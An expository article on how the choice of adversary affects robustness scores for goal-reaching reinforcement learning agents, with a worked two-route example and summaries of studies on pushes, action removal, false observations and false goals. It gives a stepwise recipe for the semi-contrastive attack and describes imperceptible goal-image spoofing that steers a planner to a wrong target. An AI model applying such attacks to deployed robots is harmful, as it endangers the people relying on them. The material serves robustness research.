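# How the choice of adversary shapes robustness tests of goal-reaching reinforcement learning agents

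## What a robustness score measures, with a worked example

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions based on states is its policy, which is now usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode.

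Researchers do much of this training in simulators, where motors and sensors work perfectly. Outside the simulator, motors slip, sensors misread, and other machines and people get in the way. In a robustness test, researchers try to find out how much this matters by interfering with the agent during an episode and recording how well it still does. The adversary is whatever chooses the interference, and it need not be malicious. It can be a fixed schedule of wind gusts or a second neural network that has learned to make the agent fall over.

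The resulting score measures how robust a particular agent is against a particular adversary. Much of the confusion about robustness comes from treating the score as a property of the agent alone.

### Goals, rewards and success rates

A goal-conditioned agent has a policy that takes both the current state and a goal as input. One network can therefore push a box to the left or right corner of a table, depending on which target it receives. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives each goal a yes-or-no test on states. When the paper's simulated robot arm pushes a box, the goal is a position, and a state passes the test if the box is within a fixed distance of that position. The agent receives a reward of 0 for each step that ends with the goal satisfied and −1 for every other step.

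Such a reward is easy to write down but hard to learn from. An untrained agent hardly ever reaches the goal, so it collects −1 at every step whatever it does and can't tell which actions are better. Hindsight experience replay addresses this by relabelling a failed episode with a goal that the episode did reach. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had stood further to the right. In the simplest version, the algorithm stores every step of the episode twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal that the final state satisfies, and recalculates the reward for the second copy, which now contains a success. This is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds, so the same record of states and actions holds under any goal. The method does need a learning algorithm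 that can use actions the current policy would not have picked. On a toy task in which the agent flips one bit at a time to match a target pattern, a standard learner handled patterns of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) still lists hindsight experience replay as the most common form of goal relabelling, and *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to robot policies that take camera images and verbal instructions.

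Interference makes hindsight replay's relabelling less reliable. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proves that hindsight replay is unbiased when the current state and action fully determine the next state and every target is reachable from every start. When outcomes are partly random, it overrates lucky ones. The paper's counterexample adds an action that sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. Hindsight replay credits that action with reaching wherever the agent landed, so the agent learns to choose it every time. An adversary whose moves the agent cannot predict also makes the world look random to the agent, even if the physics is deterministic. So when an agent trained with hindsight replay scores badly under interference, the training method may be part of the cause.

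For goal-conditioned agents, the usual score is the success rate, the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches its goal within the allowed number of steps. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that the agent enters the region around the goal at least once before the episode ends. The paper also gives a stricter measure, the expected number of steps the agent spends inside that region. A simulated humanoid that lunges at the target and falls over on arrival scores well on success rate but poorly on time at the goal.

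The definition of success can vary between tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted a robot arm's attempt to push a box as successful only if the box was within 7 centimetres of its target at the end of the episode, while in their bit-flipping task a match at any step was enough. The choice may matter little without interference, but if an adversary shoves the box off the target after the agent has delivered it, the episode counts as a failure under the first rule and a success under the second.

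Success rates differ even more from the scores in much of the robustness literature, which come from locomotion tasks, where simulated legged bodies earn reward for moving forward. A runner whose reward falls by half may have run the whole course slowly or fallen over partway through. No formula converts that reward into a share of goals reached, so evidence about one kind of score is only suggestive about the other.

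### What the adversary may do

A robustness test is meaningful only if it specifies three things besides the agent and the task. One is the channel, the part of the agent's situation that the adversary can change: the forces on the agent's body, its actions, its observations, the displayed goal, or another body in the same space. Another is the budget, which limits how large or frequent the changes may be.

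*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), a locomotion study scored by reward, defines both. Its adversary alters the agent's observations. The true state is a list of numbers s, and the agent receives an altered list s̃ in which no entry differs from the true one by more than ε (‖s̃ − s‖∞ ≤ ε). The adversary changes nothing else in the simulated world, so any harm comes from the actions the agent takes in response to the false readings.

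The same kind of budget can make nearly every agent fail on a task scored by goals reached. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained four simulated robots with a shared policy to reach separate goals on an 8×8 grid. Without an attack, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals. The adversary could change each cell of each robot's local map by at most 0.20, on a scale where 0 is empty and 1 is occupied, so it could make a wall slightly fainter or add a faint one, but it could not add a solid one. In the worst of the attack settings Ahmed tried, 2.5% of the robots reached their goals.

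The remaining item is what the adversary knows when it acts, and people state it less often. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) sorts adversaries by whether they can react to the whole history of the episode, to the current state and the time, or only to the current state by one unchanging rule. It sorts agents the same way and shows that the mathematics of the problem depends on the combination. In all of these cases, the adversary knows the agent's policy in advance. The two-route example below shows how much one extra piece of knowledge can help the adversary.

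### Worst-case success, and why tests overstate it

Write S(π, ν) for the success rate of agent π against adversary ν. Fix the channel, the budget and what the adversary may know, and let N be the set of all adversaries that these rules allow. The agent's worst-case success is then

W(π) = the minimum of S(π, ν) over every ν in N.

An adversary that attains the minimum is a best response to π. If N is infinite, there may be no such adversary, and we use the greatest lower bound instead. W(π) is what most people mean when they call an agent robust, because it is a guarantee that holds against every adversary in N. Wang and colleagues use the same construction with expected reward in place of success.

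Nobody can usually compute W(π), because N is far too large to search. What a tester does is pick some adversaries, run them all and report the lowest score. Call the set that the tester tried T. Every member of T is also in N, so the minimum over T cannot be lower than the minimum over N:

min over T of S(π, ν) ≥ W(π).

The lowest score found is therefore an upper bound on worst-case success. It equals W(π) only if the tester included a best response, and the scores don't show whether the tester did. Adding adversaries can lower the bound but never raise it. These bounds alone are also not enough to rank two agents. If one agent's lowest score is 0.6 and another's is 0.5, the tester may have searched harder for the second agent's weaknesses.

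Ahmed's three figures are upper bounds on worst-case performance. The 2.5% is the lowest score across 21 attack settings, and two training methods raised that lowest score to 59.2% and 77.5%. The strongest attacks in the set are designed to turn the policy, at each step, away from the action it would have taken on a true reading. This is a sensible stand-in for making the robots miss their goals, but an adversary that planned over the whole episode might lower the scores further. The improved policies' scores have much more room to fall than the unprotected policy's.

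The obvious way to search harder is to train an adversary against the agent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that once the agent is frozen, its reactions become part of the adversary's environment, so finding a best response is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. But reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, and the search depends on its settings. Andam and colleagues found that the settings that produce the strongest attackers against one locomotion agent often produce weak ones against another. An agent can therefore look robust because the tester tuned the attack on a different agent.

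So far this ignores sampling error, which can push the score the other way. A success rate measured over n independent episodes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an evaluation with 2,328 attackers for each agent and 1,000 episodes for each attacker. Suppose a goal-reaching test used those numbers, and every attacker truly held the agent to 50%. Each measured rate would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, but the lowest of the 2,328 rates would probably be around five points too low, because choosing the lowest favors measurements that were low by chance. Running the worst adversary again on fresh episodes and reporting the new rate fixes this with little extra computation. The new rate is an unbiased estimate of an upper bound on the agent's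 worst-case success rate.

A lower bound on worst-case success is much harder to establish, because it requires a proof about every adversary in N. Ahmed computed a related guarantee, a distance around each sampled observation within which no change can alter the agent's top choice of action. But this guarantee applies to a smoothed version of the policy, not the one that faced the attacks, and it covers single actions, whereas success depends on a sequence of them. Ahmed therefore treats it as a sanity check.

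### Fixed, random, learned, competent

The handful of adjectives that papers use for their adversaries describe different properties, so several can apply to the same adversary, even though they sound mutually exclusive.

A fixed adversary follows a rule that somebody chose before the test and that takes no account of the agent under test. A random adversary draws its moves from a set distribution and ignores both state and goal. An adversary that flips a coin to decide which door to lock is both random and fixed. A learned adversary gets its behaviour from training, but the label is not very informative unless we also know what the adversary trained against. It may have trained alongside the agent, with each adapting to the other, or it may have trained against the finished, frozen agent or a different agent.

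The word "competent" should be used only when someone has tested for competence. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (Purves, Liò and Cangea, 2022), for example, requires a consistent success rate of 1.0 against a random adversary. A learned adversary can be incompetent because training often fails. Even a competent adversary need not be a best response to any particular agent, just as a strong chess player need not be the opponent who troubles you most.

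A network that trained against other agents, passed a test of skill and was then frozen is learned, competent and fixed at once. If the agent under test never faced it in training, it is also a held-out adversary. Readers of a robustness score need to know separately whether the adversary was learned, competent, fixed and held out.

The meaning of a robustness score also depends on which adversary was used in training and which in testing. If the same adversary was used for both, a high score may show only that the agent has learned to handle that adversary. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, which studies locomotion scored by reward, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) add that training scores are ambiguous, because a high reward may mean that the adversary was weak and a low one may mean that the agent was. They therefore chose their training settings by performance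 on a separate set of altered bodies and floors, and kept a further set of altered conditions for the final test.

Ahmed also used different attacks for training and testing. The training attacks came from a frozen copy of the original, unprotected policy, while the test attacks targeted the policy being tested. The 59.2% and 77.5% figures therefore come from attacks made for the agents under test, which is stronger evidence than replaying the training attacks would have provided.

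### Two routes to one goal

In this invented example, an agent has to reach a goal by one of two routes. On the left route, it succeeds with probability 0.9 if the route is open and 0.2 if the adversary blocks it. On the right route, it succeeds with probability 0.8 if the route is open and 0.4 if it is blocked. The adversary's budget allows it to block one route per episode.

The example tests three agents. Agent L always goes left, and agent R always goes right. Agent M makes a new random choice in each episode, going left with probability 4/11 and right otherwise. The table shows each agent's success rate against five adversaries.

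| What the adversary does | Agent L | Agent R | Agent M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always blocks left | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Always blocks right | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Blocks either route with equal chance | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Knows the policy and blocks in best response | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Sees which route the agent takes, then blocks it | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

M goes left with probability 4/11 because its success rate is then the same whichever route the adversary blocks. If M goes left with probability p, its success rate is 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) when the adversary blocks left and 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) when it blocks right. These are equal at p = 4/11, where both are 6.4/11, or about 0.58. No agent that has to choose without knowing which route is blocked can guarantee more. If the adversary blocks left with probability 5/11, the left route's success rate is 0.2 × 5/11 + 0.9 × 6/11, which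 is also 6.4/11, and the right route's is the same. Every agent scores about 0.58 against that adversary, so a test that used it would find no difference between L, R and M.

Each of the three agents scores highest against at least one adversary in the table. L scores 0.90 against an adversary that always blocks right, the best result by a wide margin. R scores highest against an adversary that always blocks left and, narrowly, against one that picks a side by coin toss. M scores highest against an adversary that knows the agent's policy and plays the best response to it. A research group could accurately report any of these rows as "success under adversarial interference", and the choice of row would determine which agent looked robust.

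As in the previous part, testing against too few adversaries overstates robustness. Testing L only against the adversary that blocks right gives a score of 0.90, but L's worst-case success is 0.20. Adding the coin-tossing adversary lowers the reported score to 0.55, which is still far too high. That score is the average of 0.20 and 0.90, and an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so an adversary that chooses randomly between fixed rules can never be harsher than the harshest of those rules.

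The success rate an agent reaches in training also depends on the adversary. If an agent trains only against the adversary that always blocks left, it learns to go right and becomes agent R. It finishes training with a success rate of 0.80 against that adversary, but its worst-case success rate is 0.40.

Agents' rankings do reverse like this in real experiments. In a simulated game from Gleave and colleagues, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a second humanoid tries to stop it. The line never moves, so the runner is not strictly goal-conditioned, but it is still scored on whether it arrives. The ordinary runner lost 47% of its games to an ordinary blocker, 86% to an adversary trained against it while its policy was frozen, and less than 1% to an opponent making random movements. The researchers then blinded the runner to its opponent's position. The blinded runner did worse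 against the ordinary blocker, losing 78% of its games, but won 99% against the adversary that had beaten the sighted runner. These results don't establish which runner is more robust. The lowest success rates found were 14% for the sighted runner and 22% for the blinded one, but these are only upper bounds on each runner's worst-case success, and the adversary had trained only against the sighted runner.

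The last two rows of the table differ only in what the adversary knows. In both it knows the policy, but in the last it also sees which route the agent has taken before it acts, and M drops from 0.58 to 0.33. The adversary needs no more skill to do this, only the simple rule "block whatever route the agent is on". L and R lose nothing because their routes were already predictable. M's advantage depended entirely on the adversary not knowing which route M had drawn, so R now has the best score of the three, 0.40. For all three agents, letting the adversary see the route has exactly the same effect on the score as doubling its budget so that it could block both routes in every episode.

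The guarantee also depends on what the agent knows. If the agent could see which route was blocked before choosing, it would take the other one and succeed at least 80% of the time. With the same routes and the same one-route budget, the best guaranteed success rate is 0.80 when the agent looks first, 0.58 when neither side can look, and 0.40 when the adversary looks first.

The closest published example to this one is from McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. Their robot has to cross a mapped building to a goal while an opponent places sensors to watch it. The score is a cost, the time the robot spends in view, rather than a success rate. The opponent places the sensors after the robot has fixed its policy but without seeing which path the robot will draw, and the robot cannot detect the sensors. They treat this as a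 matrix game, with the robot's possible policies as rows and the sensor placements as columns. The robot's best plan is a random mixture of paths, as M's is. They note that this result depends on what each side can observe. A robot that could check whether a path was being watched before following it would need a different plan, which would be much harder to compute.

Finally, an adversary with an even larger budget can close both routes completely. L, R and M then all score zero, and the test is no longer solvable, meaning that no agent could reach the goal. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) notes the same danger in training locomotion agents, where an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from doing its task. A zero on such a test looks the same as a zero from an agent that fails at the first interference. M's 0.33 in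 the last row of the table is easier to interpret because we can work out that the best possible agent would have scored 0.40 on that test.

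## What the adversary can touch: bodies, actions, observations and goals

At each step of an episode, a goal-conditioned agent reads the state s and the goal g, then picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state. Each channel lets the adversary interfere with this loop at a different point.

Pushes, altered actions and other bodies change the world but leave the agent's information about it accurate. False readings and false goals corrupt that information without changing the world. The difference matters because an agent can only correct an error that leaves some trace in what it observes.

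### Pushes, missing actions and other bodies

When an adversary applies a force, as in Pinto and colleagues' locomotion experiments, the next state depends on that force as well as on s and a. The agent then observes its actual position. If a shove moves a gripper 3 centimetres off course, the gripper can head for the goal from its new position without detecting the shove, provided its motors are strong enough and enough steps remain. A steady push is harder to handle for a policy that reads only the current state, because the body's position doesn't show that the next movement will drift too. An agent with a memory can compare its actual movements with the intended ones and compensate.

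Replacing an action has a similar effect. The agent picks "left", the adversary executes "up" instead, and the next observation shows the result. An adversary that removes actions intervenes before the agent chooses, so the agent sees a shorter list of actions and picks the best of them.

*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) compares action replacement with action removal in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and two actions, in which the agent under attack faces only six distinct situations. Both adversaries learned by trial and error, saw the same information and trained for 20 rounds of 500 hands. The agent's average reward per hand was −0.02 without interference, −0.24 under learned replacement and −1.01 under learned removal. With equal training, the agent's average loss was therefore about four times as large under removal as under replacement.

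However, adversaries with equal training don't necessarily interfere equally. In a separate experiment, Kujur limited the removal adversary to three of the six situations, and the reward fell only to −0.25, about the same as under replacement. When the adversary could act in all six, learned removal lowered the reward to −0.98, and random removal lowered it almost as far, to −0.92. Removing one of two actions dictates the move, so most of the damage in the six-situation case probably comes from leaving the agent no choice. A replacement adversary that could overrule every move could dictate the same moves, so its weaker result must come from its training, from limits on what it could overrule, or from the agent's own learning, which continued during the attack. An agent that keeps learning can counter a predictable swap by choosing the opposite of the action it needs, but this doesn't work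 against removal because the needed action is unavailable.

Because learning continued, these figures are also a poor guide to tests of a frozen agent. In Leduc poker, a larger game, Kujur applied a finished removal rule to a trained agent only during evaluation, and the agent's reward fell from 0.05 to −0.58. When training continued under the rule, it fell to −2.65. The opponent was also learning, so it had time to exploit the forced moves.

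Poker also differs from goal-reaching because a hand of Kuhn poker gives the agent at most two decisions, and an opponent profits from each bad one, while a robot crossing a room makes many decisions and can often recover from a mistake. Kujur's analysis suggests when removal should still hurt, since the loss from forcing a move is roughly the probability of reaching that situation times the gap in value between the best action and the forced one. The gap is small on an open floor, where a detour adds a step or two, but at the only doorway it may be the agent's whole chance of success.

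Kujur's second test is closer to goal-reaching. On a 5×5 grid, a prey agent tries to reach a goal while a predator tries to intercept it. The prey's average reward, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.70 without interference. When it could never move up, it took another route and averaged 0.71. An adversary that learned which move to remove at each position reduced the average to −0.58. Removing actions can therefore be dangerous in a task with a goal too, although the score is still a reward and the fourfold ratio from poker may not hold.

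A second body such as that predator interferes both by blocking or shoving the agent and by appearing in its observations. In Gleave and colleagues' running game, the runner lost heavily but won almost every time once it was blinded to its opponent, so most of that adversary's effect came through what the runner saw. The runner's observations were still accurate. An agent facing another body sees the present correctly but has to predict what the other body will do next, and training may not have prepared it for unusual movements.

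### False readings of the state

When an adversary falsifies observations within a budget ε, the agent needs more than one reading to detect the deception. Any single reading the budget allows could be true, but the agent can check whether successive readings are consistent with the actions it took between them.

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tests an agent that keeps a set of positions where it might be. Each new reading rules out every position more than ε from it, and after each action the agent shifts the remaining positions according to the known physics. To choose an action, it finds each action's lowest value across those positions and takes the action whose lowest value is highest.

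The test used a square field five units wide with a fixed target. Each step subtracted 1 point from the return, and the adversary could shift each coordinate of the reading by up to 0.25, half the length of a move. An ordinary agent averaged a return of 4.08 without interference and −20.75 against an attack suited to its decision rule. The agent that tracked possible positions averaged 3.67 without interference and 1.98 under attack. These returns are for a single target and don't measure success rates over many goals, but they show that an agent can largely correct false readings. To do so, it needed an exact model of the physics and the size of the adversary's budget, both of which a real robot would know only roughly.

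The correction can also do more harm than the attack it guards against. On a coarser grid, where a false reading could be off by a whole cell, the tracking agent usually still had three or four candidate cells even without an attack. Preparing for the worst of them made it so cautious that 69.7% of its unattacked episodes reached the 1,000-step limit. Its mean return without an attack was −687, against 7.35 for the ordinary agent.

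Attacks on camera images work the same way, with a budget that limits the change to each pixel. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents of the Dreamer family, which learn an internal model of how the world changes and use it to choose actions. Without added noise, the agents succeeded in 97% to 100% of episodes on ten goal-directed robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. Averaged over a range of budgets, random pixel noise lowered success rates to 63–93%, depending on the agent, and noise optimised to disrupt the internal model lowered them to 39–66%.

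Dreamer agents carry a memory from one frame to the next, which can spread an error or help to correct it. Zhang and colleagues varied the timing of attacks on four control tasks scored by return. Under the same model-disrupting attack, the original Dreamer agent's normalised score was 0.585 when the attack altered every frame and 0.950 when it altered every fourth frame, so three clean frames between attacks were enough for a near-complete recovery. An early error can persist in memory after the attack stops, and attacking the first half of the episode did more damage (0.748) than attacking the second half (0.802).

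### Attacking an agent whose reward is all or nothing

Many observation attacks use the agent's value network, the part trained to estimate future reward. The attacker computes which small change to the observation lowers the estimated value of the agent's action, makes that change, and repeats. This works well if estimated value falls steadily as the agent's prospects worsen.

Binary goal rewards give the value network much less to learn from, because a state close to success earns the same as a hopeless one. The resulting value estimates are often inaccurate, so an attack that follows their gradient may fail. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave this as the reason for the new "semi-contrastive" attack in *ReRoGCRL*, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2024.

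1. Set separate budgets. No coordinate of the false state s̃ may differ from the true one by more than ε_s, and no coordinate of the false goal g̃ by more than ε_g. The experiments used a limit of 0.1.
2. Take the first layer of the policy network, ψ, which turns a state and a goal into 256 numbers. Attacks on this layer did more damage than attacks on later ones.
3. Construct an opposite situation by reversing the sign of the state, the goal or both, for example (−s, −g).
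4. Look for a false state and goal to which the network responds as it would to the opposite situation. In symbols, minimise −ψ(s̃, g̃)·ψ(−s, −g).
5. Take ten small steps in the direction that reduces this quantity, cut back any change that exceeds its budget, and give the result to the agent. Do this again at every time step.

A full contrastive attack would also push the network's response away from its response to similar situations. Yin and colleagues omitted this part because similar situations are hard to identify in reinforcement learning. The attacker needs the weights of the policy network but not those of the value network, which an agent doesn't need once deployed.

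The attack's results on simulated robot-arm tasks are reported as discounted returns, not success rates. The agent earns 1 for every step at the goal, and each step counts 2% less than the one before, so the most it can earn over 50 steps is about 31.8. A return of 14.8 could mean that the agent always arrives about 20 steps in and stays, or that it is at the goal from start to finish in 47% of episodes and never reaches it in the rest. An attack that only delays the agent therefore lowers the return without lowering the success rate.

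The table gives average returns for one agent trained with DDPG, a standard algorithm. The attacks in the last two columns take ten steps each, and the semi-contrastive attack reverses the signs of both the state and the goal.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Value-based attack | Semi-contrastive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 14.82 | 16.68 | 19.92 | 10.49 |
| Push a block | 12.81 | 13.61 | 15.42 | 5.42 |
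| Reach a point | 29.92 | 28.86 | 20.14 | 1.86 |
| Slide a block | 0.58 | 1.89 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

On picking and pushing, the agent did better under the value-based attack than with no attack, so a tester who used only that attack would have called the agent robust. The semi-contrastive attack lowered the return on all four tasks, although the return on sliding was already very low without an attack. Other agents resisted the semi-contrastive attack better. One trained by imitating its own relabelled episodes still scored about 21 on the reaching task under the strongest version of the attack, compared with 22 without an attack.

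Poor training data may be part of the explanation, along with binary rewards. Yin and colleagues trained their agents on fixed recordings of random behaviour, with 10% expert behaviour added for some tasks, and poor data would also produce poor value estimates. In Zhang and colleagues' later benchmark of five attacks, lowering the value estimate was the most damaging more often than any other attack, in 32 of 80 combinations of agent and task. MetaWorld's standard rewards rise as the arm gets closer to success, which probably gave those agents better value estimates for the attack to exploit. A tester can't tell in advance which kind of attack will be stronger, so it makes sense to run both.

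The results also can't show whether false states or false goals did more damage. Yin and colleagues report the two separately, but for one version of the ten-step attack, 11 of the 12 average returns listed under false states reappear, to two decimal places, under false goals. The attack also falls well short of a best response. On the reaching task, it cut the DDPG agent's return to 1.86 when it could falsify the state alone, but only to 24.70 when it could falsify both state and goal. A best response would do at least as much damage when it could falsify both, since it could leave the goal unchanged.

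### A false goal

False goals are harder to detect than false states. Physics limits which states can follow one another, so an agent can rule out impossible readings. No such limit applies to goals, so a target 2 centimetres to the left is as plausible as the true one. An agent that receives its goal once, from a single source, could detect the false goal only if it also received rewards during the test and got none on reaching the displayed target.

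When the adversary gives an agent a false goal, the agent can fail the test by following that goal perfectly. A low score under this attack therefore shows how easily the adversary can change the goal the agent acts on, but little about how well the agent controls its body.

The clearest evidence comes from *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which attacked LeWorldModel, a goal-reaching planner rather than a trained policy. LeWorldModel receives its goal as an image. An encoder network compresses the goal image and the current camera image into 192 numbers each, and a second network predicts how the numbers for the current image would change under a proposed sequence of actions. The planner tries many sequences and picks the one whose predicted end state is closest to the encoded goal.

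In the Push-T task, LeWorldModel has to push a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. The attackers drew and encoded a false goal picture with the block about 17 pixels from its true target, twice the tolerance for success. They then adjusted the pixels of the real goal picture until its encoding was close to the false picture's. No pixel could change by more than 4 brightness levels out of 255, which is too little for a person to see. They did this once, before the episode, using the encoder's weights but not the planner.

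Over 300 episodes, success fell from 87.0% to 32.3%. Random noise with twice the budget left it at 87.7%, so general sensitivity to damaged images does not explain the drop. When the researchers openly gave the planner the false goal picture, it succeeded 18.3% of the time, so the hidden change caused most of the drop that an openly false goal did. With a budget of 8 levels, the block ended up closer to the false target than to the true one in 65% of episodes, so the planner was usually still steering, but towards the wrong place.

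LeWorldModel has a built-in check that compares each predicted encoding with the next one it observes. The check flagged every isolated false camera frame. When the attackers falsified all the frames consistently, it flagged between 42% and 59% of sequences, at a setting that also flagged 5% of clean sequences. It could not flag a false goal, because the system never predicts the goal.

Bhosikar and colleagues repeated the goal attack on three other tasks. The table shows success rates with a budget of 8 levels for both the attack and the noise.

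| Task | Goal already met at start | Clean goal | False goal | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (push a block) | 0.3% | 87.0% | 21.3% | 87.7% |
| Two-Room (move to a place) | 8.4% | 86.0% | 30.0% | 87.2% |
| Reacher (pose an arm) | 0.4% | 61.2% | 26.0% | 60.4% |
| Cube (move a cube) | 73.2% | 70.0% | 53.2% | 70.8% |

Cube had by far the smallest drop of the four, 17 percentage points compared with 66 for Push-T, but this is weak evidence of robustness. In 183 of the 250 Cube episodes, the cube was already within 4 centimetres of its target before the planner acted. An arm that never moved would have scored about 73% with or without the attack, which is better than the planner scored even with a clean goal.

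In the 67 episodes where the cube had to move, success was 38.8% with a clean goal and 28.4% under attack. The 95% confidence interval for that seven-episode difference runs from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 4.5, so the data can't show whether the attack had any effect on these episodes. In the other 183, where the cube was already in place, success fell from 81.4% to 62.3% because the planner disturbed the cube more often. The overall score therefore mostly measures whether the planner leaves a correctly placed cube alone.

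The same problem could affect any test that, like this one, takes its goals from a little later in a recorded episode, because objects may hardly move in between. Testers can guard against it by reporting how many goals were already met at the start, the score of an agent that does nothing, and the success rate on the remaining episodes.

Tests that use false goal images also need to check whether redrawing the image alone lowers success. When Bhosikar and colleagues redrew the true goal for Reacher with their own software, which placed the floor pattern slightly differently, success fell from 56.0% to 27.3%. They used real recorded images for that task instead.

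### When interference corrupts the training data

Interference during training can do a different kind of harm, because hindsight relabelling overrates actions that succeed by luck. Suppose a gripper is heading for spot A when an adversary shoves it onto spot B. Relabelling stores the episode as a successful attempt to reach B and credits the gripper's actions with getting there. The gripper may then learn to repeat actions that worked only because of the shove.

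*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates a similar mistake with a football match. Alice plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan plays well, so a simple learning algorithm reinforces Alice's mistakes. The paper proposes comparing the result with the one expected given Megan's skill. For the gripper, this would mean recording the adversary's pushes and allowing for them when judging an action.

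Relabelling also hides failures. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes this as survivorship bias. In its example, a robot can take a short path through a zone that has a 75% chance of stopping it for good, or a longer, safe path. Every record relabelled with a goal beyond the zone comes from a robot that got through, so the crossing always succeeds in those records, although its true success rate is 25%. The algorithm also keeps some records with their original goals, typically one in five or one in nine. These include the failures, but there were too few of them to correct the estimate. The robot learned to take the risky path and succeeded less often than one trained without relabelling. An adversary that sometimes blocks a route creates the same bias.

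Schramm and colleagues' correction tracks both the goal the robot was pursuing and the goal substituted afterwards, then gives less weight to outcomes that relabelling makes look more common than they are. With enough data, this removes the bias.

An adversary that reacts to the displayed goal causes a further problem for relabelling, because the goal then affects how the world responds. Suppose the adversary guards whichever goal is displayed. An agent sent to A finds A blocked and wanders to B. Relabelling then records B as easy to reach, even though the adversary would have guarded B if the agent had been sent there.

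Some adversaries do not bias relabelling. Blier and Ollivier's proof still holds for an adversary that always pushes the same way at the same place, and for a timed schedule of pushes if the agent observes the time. It does not cover a barrier that seals off part of the space, even though the barrier is deterministic, because some targets become unreachable. If the adversary is still learning, old records also come from an opponent that has since changed.

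A tester who suspects that hindsight bias caused a low score should first check how the agent trained. If it trained without interference, hindsight bias can't explain the score, because the adversary can't have corrupted the training data. If it trained under interference, the tester can compare the success rate that the agent's value network predicts with the rate it achieves. A prediction that is far too high suggests hindsight bias. Switching the adversary off is not enough to check for the bias, because an agent that has learned to take risks does well once the risk is gone.

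Retraining without relabelling isn't a fair comparison either, since the agent may learn nothing. In Blier and Ollivier's experiments, a learner without relabelling failed completely once the space had six dimensions. Retraining the agent with a correction such as Schramm and colleagues' would be more informative. If the corrected agent does much better against the same adversary, the original score was low because of how the agent was trained.

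## Fixed adversaries

A fixed adversary's behavior does not depend on the agent under test, so testers can reuse it for every agent. This reduces the work of testing and makes scores repeatable. The main weakness is that an agent trained with the adversary can learn to cancel its effects, and the agent's score then measures familiarity with that adversary more than robustness.

### Forms and costs

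A constant push is the easiest fixed adversary to build because it takes only a line or two of code and no training. The only computation needed is for running the test episodes. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested agents that balance a pole on a moving cart. They applied a steady sideways force to the pole at seven strengths from 0 to 6.

Changing a body's mass or friction takes just as little computation, because the tester only multiplies a number in the simulator before the episode begins. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of 220 test settings, mostly changes to gravity, mass, friction and motor strength. The tasks include locomotion, simple mazes and an arm that reaches for a point, but the results are normalised scores, not success rates. Testing one agent on its share of the grid takes thousands of simulated episodes.

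A scripted rule can react to the state, the agent's action or the goal. One of Chen and colleagues' scripts for the mazes removes part of any movement towards the agent's goal, and Purves and colleagues use a scripted adversary in their goal-reaching task DigitFlip. Someone has to write the script, and it may be simpler than its users think. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a popular test in which a team of agents fights an enemy team and is scored on the share of battles it wins. It says the enemy uses the game's handcrafted tactics. But *SMAClite* (2023) reports that changing the enemy's difficulty level had no effect, and concludes that the enemy units follow a single order throughout, to advance on one point and attack.

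The fixed adversary that takes the most compute is an opponent trained once, then frozen and reused for every agent. Vinitsky and colleagues trained ten locomotion agents, each with its own adversary, in 12 hours on two rented machines, which cost about $7 at the prices they give. Those adversaries can then test any number of agents. By contrast, in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained three new adversaries for every agent they tested, each for up to twice as many steps as the agent.

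How hard a frozen opponent is to beat depends on the agent facing it. *BRExIt* (2022) describes three copies of one game-playing agent, frozen after 200,000, 400,000 and 600,000 training episodes. The earliest copy was the weakest when the copies played each other, but the hardest to beat for an agent that searched ahead through possible moves. Andam and colleagues also found that the effect of their locomotion attacks depended on the victim.

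### How an agent cancels a familiar adversary

Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a robot walking east in a crosswind. If the wind always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north. Suppose the lean exactly balances a wind of force w. If the wind stops, an unbalanced force of w remains, and if the wind reverses, the unbalanced force is 2w. The robot may fall in either case, despite its excellent score in the north wind.

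Adding noise to the wind at every step doesn't help much. If the noise is small, the robot can still lean against the average wind. If it is large, the gusts cancel out over time, and the robot never faces a strong, steady wind from one side.

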